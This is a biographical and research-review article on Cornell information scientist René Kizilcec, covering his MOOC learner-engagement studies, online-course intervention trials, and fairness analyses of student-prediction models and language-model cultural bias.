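# René Kizilcec: career and research from Stanford's online courses to Cornell information science

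## Education, posts, collaborators and awards

René Kizilcec is an associate professor of information science at Cornell University who studies how students and teachers use technology and how it affects them. He became known for early research on massive open online courses (MOOCs), which are free or cheap, open to anyone, and often have tens of thousands of learners. His later work covers the algorithms that universities use to predict which students will struggle, and large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to generate text, such as those behind ChatGPT. He directs Cornell's Future of Learning Lab and leads the National Tutoring Observatory, which collects records of tutoring sessions for research.

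Kizilcec bases much of this work on randomized experiments, in which researchers assign people to conditions by chance so that they can attribute later differences between groups to the conditions. He often runs these experiments in real courses, and often asks whether a technology serves some groups of students better than others. In his online CV, last updated in February 2026, he lists more than a hundred peer-reviewed papers, including two in *Science* and four in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

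### From summer camps to the Lytics Lab

Kizilcec earned a first-class degree in philosophy and economics at University College London in 2011. He told Alex Sarlin in *Teaching AI to Teach*, an episode of the podcast EdTech Insiders, that his interest in education came from a summer camp in the United States, where he taught children to program by sitting with them and writing code together. He went back three summers in a row, throughout his undergraduate years. In 2010 and 2011 he was technology director of a camp in McLean, Virginia, where he designed the programming classes and ran training workshops for teachers.

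At Stanford, too, Kizilcec started outside education. He came to do a doctorate in communication and first worked on car interfaces, a problem in human–computer interaction. Then MOOCs appeared. John Mitchell, a Stanford computer scientist, had built a platform called CourseWare with six undergraduates in 2009, and according to Stanford d.school's *John Mitchell*, it helped inspire the university's first MOOCs. Coursera and Udacity grew out of Stanford, and edX followed from Harvard and MIT. Kizilcec told Sarlin that things moved very fast and nobody quite understood what was going on, and that the present situation with AI reminds him of that time.

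In September 2012 five doctoral students started meeting informally to discuss what they might do with the data coming in from Stanford's courses. According to Stanford Lytics Lab's *About Lytics*, Kizilcec was the only one from communication. Chris Piech and Chinmay Kulkarni were computer scientists, Sherif Halawa was an electrical engineer and Emily Schneider studied education. The group then asked Mitchell and Roy Pea, a professor of education, to direct its research. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Lytics Lab promoted as part of Year of Learning initiative* (2015) gives much the same account. "Lytics" is short for learning analytics, the study of learning through the data learners leave in digital systems.

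Stanford made Mitchell vice provost for online learning in 2012 and vice provost for teaching and learning in 2014, so the lab became his office's unofficial research group. Lab members could take findings directly to Stanford's course designers, who could bring questions back. In autumn 2013, Mitchell and education professor Mitchell Stevens turned the lab's meetings into a for-credit seminar. Candace Thille, who directed the Open Learning Initiative, later joined them as a director of the lab.

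The lab also did a lot of work to prepare its data, which came from Coursera, the NovoEd platform and Stanford's own installation of the edX software. The raw exports were often unreadable, so the group built a system to convert them into files that ordinary statistics packages could handle, according to Stanford University's *Research*. It also compiled a set of 30,000 anonymised, hand-labelled forum posts for other researchers to use. Kizilcec added a master's degree in statistics in 2015, and the participants for his doctoral project were already enrolled in the online courses.

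His first co-authors came from the founding group. He, Piech and Schneider wrote a 2013 paper that sorted MOOC learners by how they took part in a course. He and Schneider then studied why people sign up and developed a standard survey question to measure their reasons. He and Halawa studied which learners drop out.

Kizilcec's psychological research came largely through Geoffrey Cohen, a Stanford psychologist who studies belonging and identity. With Andrew Saltarelli and Justin Reich of MIT, they tested short writing exercises meant to help learners in less developed countries finish their courses. *Science* published the results in January 2017, and the Stanford report *Brief interventions help online learners persist with coursework, research finds* (2017) describes Kizilcec, the lead author, as a doctoral candidate. Reich later worked with him on a much larger follow-up across courses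 from Stanford, Harvard and MIT. In later papers, Saltarelli and Kizilcec examined whether a diversity statement or a welcoming message changes who joins a course and who stays.

At Stanford, Kizilcec also studied with Jeremy Bailenson whether a video lecture should show the instructor's face, and whether a robot or an animated figure could replace the lecturer. In 2016 he published a solo paper on how much an algorithmic interface should explain about itself for users to trust it. The paper had little to do with MOOCs, but he returned to the question at Cornell and won his largest individual grant for it.

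Bailenson and Cohen were the main advisers on his dissertation, *Identity, threat, and belonging in online learning environments* (2017), and Mitchell, Thille and Jeff Hancock also advised. Psychologists already knew that students in a classroom may do worse when they feel they do not belong or experience social identity threat, the fear of being judged less capable because of a group one belongs to. Kizilcec argued that the same thing can happen online, where a single course may serve people from very different cultures and backgrounds. He brought together wording and images that designers can use to reduce the threat. He also examined when to show different people different versions of a course, and how one cue changes the effect of another. Stanford gave him its Nathan Maccoby Outstanding Dissertation Award for 2017.

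### Arizona State and Cornell

Kizilcec spent 2017–18 at Arizona State University as an assistant research professor in its school of computing and informatics. Unlike people taking a MOOC, who can leave with almost no consequences, Arizona State's online students were working towards degrees. He compared their results with those of students on campus and studied which course design choices might help the online students.

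Kizilcec joined Cornell's Department of Information Science as an assistant professor in 2018 and became an associate professor in 2024. He also belongs to the university's graduate fields in communication and physics. At Cornell he founded the Future of Learning Lab, which covers schools, universities and professional training. He told Sarlin that the lab's early work relied on randomized trials of ways to support students. The lab also developed research on fairness and bias in AI systems, and has recently focused on tutoring.

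Kizilcec has taught a course on learning analytics eight times since 2019, and in 2025 he added one on AI in organizations. He served on Cornell's presidential task force on undergraduate admissions in 2022–23, while his lab was publishing on admissions, and joined the university's committee on generative AI in education in 2025.

Kizilcec's collaborators changed along with his research questions. In 2017 he wrote a handbook chapter with Christopher Brooks, of the University of Michigan's School of Information, on what MOOCs offer as a research tool. While Kizilcec was at Cornell, the two began studying models that predict which students will succeed, and Renzhe Yu joined them. In 2022 the Schmidt Futures Foundation gave the three $475,000 to study whether such models are fair and whether a model built at one institution works at another. Yu and Kizilcec have also asked whether a model that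 predicts dropout should include attributes such as race or gender.

Kizilcec has worked on admissions research with Thorsten Joachims, a Cornell computer scientist. Jinsook Lee, a doctoral student in the lab, works with both men. Lee studies how policy changes would redistribute places at a college, how applicants' essays differ from AI-generated ones, and how arbitrary an admissions algorithm can be.

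Olga Viberg studies culture. She and Kizilcec compared students' worries about privacy in five countries and teachers' trust in AI in six. They then worked with Yan Tao and Ryan Baker to measure whose cultural values LLMs reflect. According to LearnLab's *Ongoing Efforts*, Baker was the main founder of educational data mining, a neighbouring field that develops methods for exploring large datasets from schools and universities. He and Kizilcec shared a $500,000 grant in 2021 to make a commercial learning platform, Realizeit, usable for research.

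Allison Koenecke and Emma Harvey, both at Cornell when they wrote with Kizilcec, work on the harm that LLMs and chatbots may do to particular users. Reich is a co-investigator on the tutoring project, with Ken Koedinger of Carnegie Mellon University and Rachel Slama of Cornell. Kirk Vanacore works with Kizilcec on the project's computing side, including using AI to label what happens in a tutoring session.

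A fair part of Kizilcec's published work is not about education. With Natalie Bazarova and Drew Margolin, he has studied how people object to offensive posts on social media, under a National Science Foundation grant of about $1.2 million. With the physician Dennis Shung, he has tested an LLM tool that advises doctors on gastrointestinal bleeding. Like his education research, these projects examine how people respond to a system they are given.

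### Awards, the CAREER grant and conference work

The prizes from one conference trace the change of subject rather well. Learning at Scale is an annual meeting of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body in computing, and Kizilcec has shared its best paper award four times:

| Year | Subject of the winning paper | Papers submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A writing exercise to narrow gender and social-class gaps among MOOC learners in China | 105 |
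| 2018 | The effect of a data-driven course-planning tool on college grades | 58 |
| 2019 | Whether a diversity statement can increase diversity in MOOCs | 70 |
| 2023 | A prediction model as a replacement for standardized tests in college admissions | 83 |

He has also helped to run the conference, as programme co-chair in 2020, general chair in 2022 and chair of the steering committee from 2023 to 2025. In 2026 he was general co-chair of the Festival of Learning, another gathering in the field.

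The Jacobs Foundation, which funds research on how children learn, made him a research fellow in 2021, with 165,000 Swiss francs for 2022 to 2024. The fellowship funded his work on hybrid learning, in which pupils use learning software alongside ordinary teaching, in secondary schools with few resources. He argued for this work, in the Jacobs Foundation's *Rene Kizilcec*, on the grounds that such schools often find it easier to buy devices than to find more qualified teachers, and that they close more often. He wanted to see how teachers and students use the software in order to improve "technology design, marketing, and ultimately learning outcomes", as quoted in India Education Diary's *Cornell University*.

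In 2023 he won a CAREER grant, the National Science Foundation's award for early-career faculty, worth $807,582 over five years. The project addresses teachers' trust in software that flags students at risk of failing, and how they use it. According to the project summary, ECR Hub's *Improving educators' trust in and effective uses of predictive learning analytics*, earlier research had concentrated on the technical side of these systems, while studies of failed deployments pointed to social, psychological and cultural causes.

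The plan involves 3,600 American educators. In three online randomized trials, Kizilcec shows them a simulated warning system and varies how he presents it, for example by stressing that its procedure is fair or by revealing more of how it works. He then runs a "noise audit", giving educators the same information about students and measuring how much they agree on what to do. The last step is a field experiment on a university campus, testing whether an improved warning process gets faculty to contact students who need help. That step matters most because the trials measure what educators say they intend to do, which may differ from what they actually do. The project runs until 2028.

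Kizilcec won a Sloan Research Fellowship in computer science in 2024. The fellowship pays $75,000 over two years to promising early-career researchers in the United States and Canada, and 126 received it that year, according to Columbia IEOR's *Daniel Lacker Wins 2024 Sloan Research Fellowship* (2024). Kizilcec's doctorate is in communication, but the fellowship's seven fields include neither communication nor education.

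Kizilcec won two best paper awards in 2025, both for work with Harvey and Koenecke. CHI, the ACM's conference on human–computer interaction, gave one to *Don't Forget the Teachers* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2025), a study of the harms that educators see in LLMs. FAccT, the ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, gave the other to *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025), which presents a way to test whether a chatbot serves people worse when they write in a minority dialect. It was one of several winners at FAccT, where the committee praised the method because others can extend it (*Announcing Best Paper Awards*, 2025). The National Science Foundation's records link both papers to the CAREER grant. Neither paper is about flagging students at risk, but the grant also covers trust in educational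 AI more broadly, and LLMs had become a large part of that by 2025.

Kizilcec's most recent honour is the Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel Research Award, which the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation gives each year to about 20 internationally recognised researchers from outside Germany. The award is worth €60,000, according to Ruhr University Bochum's notice about another recipient, *Bessel Prize for Benjamin Joachimi* (2026). Kizilcec dates his award to 2026, but the foundation lists him under its 2025 programme, with educational psychology and machine learning as his research fields.

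He is also a visiting scholar at the University of Technology Sydney until January 2027. According to UTS CIC's *Welcome visiting scholar Rene Kizilcec!*, his visit focuses on generative AI in teaching and research, including assessment, feedback and tools that help researchers analyse interviews and other qualitative data.

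## Course logs and field experiments with online learners

The first MOOCs drew tens of thousands of people, but most didn't finish, and critics made much of this. In *Deconstructing Disengagement*, Kizilcec, Piech and Schneider (2013) objected that a completion rate only separates learners who pass from everyone else. Someone who watches every lecture but skips the homework counts as a failure, just like someone who opens one video and leaves. Since a MOOC is free to join and has no penalty for quitting, both may have got what they came for. The researchers used course logs, the platform's records of what each learner watched and submitted, to sort learners into finer groups that course designers could still use.

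### Sorting learners by what they did

Kizilcec and his co-authors studied three Stanford computer science courses, one at high-school level with 46,096 active learners, one at undergraduate level with 26,887 and one at graduate level with 21,108. For each assessment period, typically a week, they gave every learner a label and a number: "on track" (3) for doing the assignment on time, "behind" (2) for handing it in late, "auditing" (1) for skipping it but watching a video or doing a quiz, and "out" (0) for doing nothing.

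The paper's example is a learner in the graduate course who did five assignments on time, handed in the sixth late and then only watched videos. With T for on track, B for behind and A for auditing, that record is [T, T, T, T, T, B, A, A, A]. The team scored T as 3, B as 2 and A as 1, and computed the L1 norm of the scores, which is their sum when none are negative. Here it is 5 × 3 + 2 + 3 × 1 = 20.

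A sum ignores the order of a learner's activity. Someone who watched videos for three periods, handed in one assignment late and then did five on time would also score 20. A more serious problem is that a learner who watches videos in all nine periods gets the same score, 9, as one who does three assignments on time and then stops participating, although any useful sorting should separate them.

The last step was k-means, an algorithm that divides items into a chosen number of groups. It puts each item in the group with the nearest average, recalculates the averages and repeats until the groups settle. Because the result depends partly on a random start, the team ran it a hundred times and kept the best fit. In all three courses it produced the same four patterns:

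| Pattern | What the learners did | High school | Undergraduate | Graduate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing | Attempted most of the assignments | 27% | 8% | 5% |
| Auditing | Watched videos for most of the course, with few or no assignments | 6% | 6% | 9% |
| Disengaging | Started like completers, then faded, usually in the first third | 28% | 12% | 6% |
| Sampling | Watched videos in one or two periods, often a single video | 39% | 74% | 80% |

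The team probably did not rely on sums alone. When they asked for five groups in the undergraduate course, the samplers split into people who watched a video at the start and people who watched one later. Sums could not produce that split, because a video adds 1 to the sum whenever somebody watches it. The split could come from comparing two learners period by period and adding up the differences, which is another common use of the L1 norm. By that measure, the two learners with 20 points are 14 points apart.

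A course can have a low completion rate even when few learners give up partway. In the graduate course, 95% of active learners did not complete, but most of them had barely started. Only 6% of active learners began like completers and then gave up, compared with 28% in the high-school course, so a tool for keeping struggling students would have had far more people to help in the high-school course.

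The auditors interested the team most because they stayed with a course without earning credit. In the high-school course, they rated their experience almost as highly as completers did, at 0.89 against 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the undergraduate course the gap was wider, at 0.73 against 0.87. But only about one in seven auditors answered those surveys, and those who did may well have been happier than the rest.

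The grouping was robust within these courses. Adding a label for passing an assignment, or dropping the "behind" label, left at least 94% of the undergraduate course's learners in the same group. The average silhouette score, which compares how close learners are to their own group with how close they are to the others, was 0.8 out of a maximum of 1.

The 2013 method held up less well elsewhere. Ferguson and Clow (2015), in *Examining engagement*, repeated the analysis on four Open University courses on the FutureLearn platform, with about 34,000 participants. FutureLearn attaches a discussion to every step of a course, and these courses had no binding deadlines. Ferguson and Clow took the 2013 method to mean clustering on the sums of the weekly lists. They found clear equivalents of Completing and Sampling, but the two groups in between were unclear. The four-group solution had an average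 silhouette score of 0.67, the worst fit of any number of groups they tried from three to eight. Suspecting that the sums lost useful information, they clustered the full weekly lists instead and again recovered only those two patterns, so the failure does not depend on how the original method is interpreted.

They then devised a scoring system that counted discussion. Each week a learner got 1 point for viewing content, 2 for commenting, 4 for a late assessment and 8 for one on time. This gave seven groups. Samplers were at one end and Keen Completers at the other, with Late Completers close to Keen Completers. The other four differed mainly in when people left: Strong Starters left after the first assessment, Returners after the second, Mid-way Dropouts around halfway and the Nearly There group just before the end.

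Only five of the seven groups appeared in all four courses, partly because one course was shorter and another had just three assessments. Most standard techniques for choosing the number of groups gave no useful result, and two indicated seven. Ferguson and Clow warned that it is "relatively easy to produce good 'storytelling' from data clusters", and that caution applies to their seven groups as much as to the original four. It seems safe to say that many people visit a course briefly and a smaller number do nearly everything, but the categories in between depend on how a course works and what the analyst decides to count.

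Course logs also don't establish causes. In the graduate course, completers wrote an average of about seven forum posts and auditors about half a post. Discussion may keep people in the course, or committed people may like to discuss, and only an experiment could distinguish these explanations.

### The gap between countries

Kizilcec found the problem for his best-known experiments in course logs. He and his colleagues matched completion records for about 1.8 million people who had enrolled in Stanford's MOOCs between 2012 and 2015 with the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. Learners from countries with a lower index were less likely to finish, a pattern they called the global achievement gap. *Closing global achievement gaps in MOOCs* (Kizilcec, Saltarelli and colleagues, 2017), published in *Science*, contrasts this gap with the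 hope that free courses would democratize education. Between 2012 and 2015, 39% of the more than 25 million people who enrolled in MOOCs came from less developed countries.

Kizilcec thought the obvious explanations, slow internet connections and weak English, might not be enough, because people in poorer countries who take MOOCs tend to be well educated and highly motivated. He proposed social identity threat as a further cause. A learner in Lagos, for example, might worry that others in an American university's course will think less of Nigerians. Earlier research had found that such worry can impair working memory, which people need to follow an argument or solve a problem. The learner may also see a setback as proof of not belonging, where another student would dismiss it.

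The team adapted two exercises that Cohen had used in classrooms. In the value-relevance affirmation, learners wrote about how taking the course reflected and served their most important values. According to Chief Learning Officer's *Beware the Subjective Achievement Factors in MOOCs*, writing about core values makes a threat matter less to a person's sense of self-integrity. In the social-belonging exercise, learners read and summarised accounts by earlier students who had at first doubted that they belonged but grew more comfortable with time, and also wrote advice of their own. This was meant to show that such doubts are normal and not limited to one group. A control group read and wrote about study skills, which earlier work had found to make no difference, according to MIT's *Small interventions, big effects*.

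The researchers randomly assigned learners to these activities, first in a Stanford computer science course with 2,286 learners and then in a Harvard public policy course with 1,165. Stanford reported that in less developed countries, both activities doubled persistence (how much of the course material people went on to use) and essentially removed the gap. With the affirmation, completion in those countries rose from 17% to 41%, which reversed the gap.

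Those are striking effects for a short piece of writing, but they come from few people. Only 16% of the learners in the Stanford course, about 370, were in less developed countries, which is about 120 for each of the three activities if they were split evenly. A rise of 24 percentage points between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The rise is unlikely to be pure chance, but the true effect could easily be much smaller.

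Random assignment also shows that the exercise changed what people did, but not why. Kizilcec said only that the result "suggests" that social identity threat can hold learners back. In one of the courses, the affirmation slightly lowered completion in developed countries. This fits the theory, since some earlier studies had found that affirmation can make people disengage when they are not under threat.

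### An eight-minute plan

A few months later Kizilcec and Cohen published a second pair of experiments in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, this time on planning. The experiments ran in two Stanford courses and involved about 18,000 people from more than 80 countries. According to Stanford's *An 8-minute exercise helps some online learners overcome obstacles* (2017), learners first wrote down two good things that could come of the course and two obstacles in the way. They then turned the obstacles into "if-then" plans, such as making coffee if they felt too tired to study after work. The if-then form is meant to settle the response in advance, so the learner does not have to decide while tired.

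Across all learners, the exercise made no real difference. Kizilcec and Cohen then separated individualist cultures, such as the United States, from collectivist ones, such as China and India, where the good of the group counts for more. In individualist cultures, learners who did the exercise were 32% more likely to complete the first course and 15% more likely to complete the second, but the exercise had no effect in collectivist cultures.

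These gains are relative. About 10% of MOOC learners finish, as do about 25% of highly committed ones. A 32% gain would raise completion from 25% to 33%, or from 10% to just over 13%. The largest gain, 78%, was among learners in individualist countries whose obstacles were easy to overcome, such as work or family obligations. It is also the least reliable figure, because it comes from a subgroup within a subgroup.

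Kizilcec offered two explanations for the cultural difference. People in collectivist cultures reported harder obstacles, such as a three-day internet outage, which a plan could not fix. If-then plans also assume considerable personal control over events, and survey answers from Indian participants suggested to the researchers that the plans oversimplified their situations. He thought these learners might do better with social accountability, where they tell friends about the course and the friends help them keep at it.

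He was nevertheless optimistic about the exercise. It cost nothing and took minutes, and he said it could help millions of people, especially if course providers aimed it at those likely to benefit. *Facilitating goal setting and planning to enhance online self-regulation of learning* (2021) reports a later trial of the same technique in five MOOCs, which compared it with setting a goal alone and with no exercise. The three groups did not differ significantly in engagement, performance or reaching their goals. The paper suggests that the technique may work better for a task that people finish in one sitting than for one that lasts weeks.

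### The test in 247 courses

All four of the 2017 experiments covered too few courses to show whether their results apply to online courses generally, and recruiting more learners would not have fixed this. Eighteen thousand people are enough to test whether an exercise works in two particular courses, but two courses are too small a sample to represent the rest.

The researchers set out to fix this. Reich told Young (2020), in *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and ‘Deflating’ — Result*, that the team had expected to work for six to nine months, get similar results and be "heroes". The work took two and a half years. From September 2016 to May 2019, the team tested five exercises in 247 courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford, with 269,169 registered students from nearly every country. *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education* (Kizilcec, Reich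 and colleagues, 2020) reported the results in June 2020.

The value-relevance affirmation was one of the five. Three others were exercises in planning ahead, which the researchers group under "self-regulation". In one, they asked students when and how they would fit the coursework into their lives. An earlier trial with 60,000 students had found that long-term planning raised completion by up to 29% among committed learners fluent in English. The team also tested social accountability by asking students to choose someone to hold them to their progress. They predicted that this would help most in less individualistic countries, much as Kizilcec had proposed in 2017.

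The researchers preregistered their work, filing their predictions and analysis plan before seeing the data, and did so again between waves of data collection. With so many courses, countries and exercises, some combination will always look promising by chance. Researchers can write that combination down as a prediction and test it on the next wave of students.

None of the five exercises significantly raised completion overall. The team had predicted medium to large effects like those in the earlier trials. They concluded that expanding to many different courses can cut the average effect to about a tenth of its earlier size. The self-regulation exercises made students more active, but only for the first few weeks.

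The affirmation worked best, raising completion among learners in less developed countries in both years of the study, but only in courses that already had a global achievement gap. Harvard's *Another disappointment for MOOCs* (2020) puts the gain at "almost 3 percent". That is about an eighth of the 24-point rise in the *Science* paper if it means percentage points, and far less if it means a relative gain. The gain still closed the gap in those courses. In some courses without a gap, the affirmation lowered these learners' completion.

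This pattern is roughly what social identity threat would predict. If the exercise works by relieving a threat, it should help where people feel threatened and do little, or some harm, where they don't. But a gap in completion is only an indirect sign of threat, since course difficulty, language or poor internet connections could also cause one. The result therefore supports the theory but doesn't prove it.

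An instructor who wants to offer the affirmation only where it helps also needs to know beforehand whether a course will have a gap, and the team found little evidence that machine learning could predict this. They also used data from the first year to train algorithms that chose an exercise for each student in the second, but this worked no better than giving students nothing or assigning exercises at random. Small samples within each course may be part of the problem. The study averaged about 1,100 students per course, split among several exercises and a control group, so it could estimate the average effect across courses well but not the effect in any single course.

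Reich called the outcome "depressing, frustrating and deflating", and Kizilcec found it "humbling and disheartening". Both blamed the way their field treats context. Reich objected to how research funding usually progresses, from design work to a small pilot and then to a trial at one site. He would rather researchers take something that works in one place and ask what they must change for it to work in another.

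Kizilcec related the point to an old complaint from teachers that their classroom is different. Researchers who accept this completely, he said, can "throw all the science out and make every classroom a snowflake classroom". He thinks that findings can generalize once researchers understand the conditions the findings depend on, and that learning science has neglected those conditions. In 2017, when the planning exercise failed in collectivist cultures, he had already said that an established result will not necessarily replicate everywhere.

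His position is reasonable, but the 2020 study gives it only modest support. The researchers identified one condition that mattered for completion, the presence of a gap, but could not predict when there would be one. A simpler explanation for some of the shrinkage is that the original effects were probably partly due to luck, since small trials with large effects attract more attention than small trials with none and so are more likely to be scaled up.

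Later research has not restored hope for a cheap exercise that works everywhere. *System-, teacher-, and student-level interventions for improving participation in online learning* (Asanov, Asanov and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments with more than 45,000 high school students in Ecuador. Unlike people taking a MOOC, these students had to answer to teachers and schools. Neither encouraging messages nor having students plan and team up with peers had a significant effect. Central monitoring of the online learning mattered more.

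Many promising interventions, in education and elsewhere, do much less at scale, as Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Nudges*. They analysed 123 randomized trials of nudges, small changes meant to steer behaviour, covering more than 20 million people, and traced part of the variation in effects to how motivated people already are. That could matter for MOOCs, where learners range from people who will finish whatever happens to people who only want to watch one video.

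Researchers in other fields now cite the 2020 study as a warning. *Digital Choice Architecture in Medical Education*, an article from February 2026, takes it to mean that such exercises may need targeting and personalization in online medical courses. Kizilcec and his colleagues had already tried to target the exercises with a quarter of a million students, but their algorithms did no better than chance.

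## Tests of algorithms and language models for bias

### Explaining a grade

No instructor can grade essays for thousands of people, so early MOOCs had learners grade each other. A learner's final grade was usually the mean or median of the grades their peers gave. Piech and his colleagues made these grades 30% more accurate with an algorithm that corrects for harsh, lenient and unreliable graders, but most learners still thought they were getting a simple average. It was unclear how to tell learners about the correction or how they would react.

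A classroom episode suggested that more openness might not always help. Students in a large course noticed that some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. They calmed down when the instructor promised to adjust the grades statistically, but became upset again when he or she announced both the original and the adjusted grades. Kizilcec recreated these stages in a MOOC for *How Much Information?* (2016).

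Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 learners to one of three versions of the page showing their essay grade. One gave only the grade. Another also explained that an algorithm had adjusted it for the peers' bias and accuracy. The most detailed version also listed the peers' original grades and the adjustments. Learners then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. He averaged these ratings into a trust score from 0 to 6. Because learners had also graded their own essays, he could identify those who got over two points less than they expected.

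| What the page contained | Trust, grade lower than expected | Trust, grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and peers' grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The explanation seems to have restored some trust among disappointed learners, but the extra data seems to have removed it. Kizilcec theorized that people can accept a bad result if they think the procedure is fair. The peers' grades may have confused the learners or drawn their attention back to the result.

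The explanation closed the gap partly because satisfied learners who read it trusted the system less than those who saw only a grade. With an average of 17 people behind each number in the table, that drop and some of the other differences may be due to chance. The explanation also presented the algorithm as a correction for bias, so learners may have responded more to the reassurance than to the information. Kizilcec listed the small sample and the reliance on self-reports as limitations.

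A later experiment, *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, found that making an AI system's workings interpretable did not reliably raise trust, while feedback on how its predictions turned out did more to raise it. This is compatible with Kizilcec's finding that transparency had no overall effect and mattered only to people who felt let down.

### Predicting who will drop out

People can trust an algorithm that treats them unfairly, so a university also has to check what the algorithm does. Algorithmic fairness concerns whether a system's errors and benefits fall equally on different groups, and whether a system is judged fair depends on which errors one counts.

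Suppose a college has two groups of 100 students and a model that flags likely dropouts. In group A, 20 students drop out and the model flags 10 of them. In group B, 40 drop out and it flags 30. It also wrongly flags 8 students in each group who stay. The model is right about 82 students in both groups, so it is fair if fairness means equal accuracy. But it misses half the dropouts in group A and only a quarter in group B, which disadvantages group A if a flag brings a call from an adviser. If a flag instead makes teachers expect less of a student, group B is worse off, because the model wrongly flags 8 of the 60 students who stay, compared with 8 of 80 in group A.

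In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) tested whether it helps to tell a model which group a student belongs to. (This is Hansol Lee, not the Jinsook Lee of the admissions research.) Leaving such information out may stop a model from marking students down for their background, while including it may let the model interpret the same grades differently for students in different circumstances. They used records from a large American public university, covering 93,457 students on campus and 24,198 in fully online degrees, and counted anyone who didn't return the following autumn as a dropout.

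They built two versions of each model. One used 58 pieces of information, including first-term grades, course load and school record. The other left out four of these: gender, financial need, whether a student was the first in the family to attend college, and whether the student belonged to an underrepresented minority. They trained the models on earlier cohorts and tested them on students who entered in 2018, which is how a university would have to use them.

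The four attributes made almost no difference to performance. Among online students, the better of the two algorithms identified 67.3% of dropouts with the attributes and 67.1% without them. Among on-campus students, it identified 54.1% either way. Its accuracy on campus was 83.9%, but about 83% of those students stayed, so a model that predicted no dropouts would have been nearly as accurate.

One reason for the null result is that the attributes alone predicted dropout very poorly. Including them also hardly changed the model's fairness. With or without them, the campus model performed unequally between groups on all four attributes, especially in the share of dropouts it identified.

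Including the attributes slightly changed how the models ranked students by risk. In the online model, students without high financial need moved up the risk list by an average of about 105 places out of 6,939, and students with high need moved down by 60. Because high-need students drop out more often, Yu and his co-authors saw this as a slight correction of an existing inequality and recommended including the attributes.

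That recommendation is debatable. If advisers work down the list offering help, moving poorer students down delays their help. The change is an improvement only if a high risk score does more harm than good. The researchers also argue that deliberately ignoring race is a "colorblind" approach that preserves the status quo, and they rely more on that argument than on the data. They acknowledge that the attributes might matter more at a university with larger gaps between groups.

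### Ranking applicants without race

*Ending affirmative action harms diversity without improving academic merit* (2024), by Jinsook Lee, Harvey, Kizilcec and their co-authors, examines how the US Supreme Court's 2023 decision to end race-conscious admissions would affect an algorithm that ranks applicants to a selective university. Removing race from the algorithm made the top-ranked pool less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic merit, according to a summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment at the same university. It also made outcomes more arbitrary for most applicants, because their ranks depended more on chance differences in how the algorithm was trained.

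The results probably differ from those of the dropout study because the two models predict different things. Race and the other attributes did little to help predict who would drop out. An admissions model is trained on past decisions, and if those decisions took race into account, race helps to predict them.

A less diverse pool at the top of a ranking doesn't necessarily produce a less diverse class, because the effect depends on how closely admissions officers follow the ranking. In the 2026 experiment, officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, but the university didn't admit or reject anyone on the score alone.

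### Placing language models on a map of values

Researchers can later check whether a dropout model's predictions were right. Part of the concern with LLMs is about values, and a question such as how important God is has no correct answer. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024) therefore compared models' answers with survey answers from people in different countries. Kizilcec was the senior author.

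The team took ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which together had 393,536 responses from 112 countries and territories. They cover happiness, trust in others, respect for authority, petitions, God, homosexuality, abortion and national pride, and include two indexes of political priorities and personal autonomy. Five countries lacked valid answers to at least one question, leaving 107.

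The researchers then put the same questions to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The instruction began "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question" and asked for only a score or option number, such as 1 for very happy or 4 for not at all happy. They repeated each question with ten wordings of the instruction, using phrases such as "typical person" or "world citizen", and averaged the results. They could not do this for GPT-3 because OpenAI withdrew it too early.

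To turn ten answers into a point on a map, they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sums of answers that best capture how people differ. They first converted each answer to a standard score *z*, the number of standard deviations above or below the human average. The first weighted sum is

PC1 = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*z*₁₀

where the weights *w* come from the human data. PC2 is a similar sum with different weights. The position on the map is then

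*x* = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and *y* = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01.

The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and gender equality. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. The two axes account for 39% of the variation in people's answers, so countries close together on the map can still differ a good deal.

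The team measured cultural bias as the straight-line distance between a model and a country:

*d* = √((*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*y*₁ − *y*₂)²)

A model at (3, 1) and a country at (0, −3) would be √(9 + 16) = 5 units apart, close to the measured distance of 5.14 between GPT-3.5-turbo and Jordan.

All five models leaned towards self-expression and were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Any model with a single default position has to be far from some countries, but OpenAI could have changed which countries its models were near. Tao and colleagues suggest that the lean may come from the English prompts, the training text or the developers' values, but their test can't separate these causes.

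They also tried a simple remedy, cultural prompting, which tells the model to answer as a person from a named country. For Thailand, the instruction was "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand". Earlier studies had found that asking in the local language didn't work well, and training a separate model for each country is expensive.

| Model | Average distance without cultural prompting | With cultural prompting | Countries where the distance fell |
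|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The last column counts any improvement, however small, so GPT-3 scores 80.4% even though its distance barely changed on average. The distances for the three newest models changed much more. For Jordan, GPT-4o's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36.

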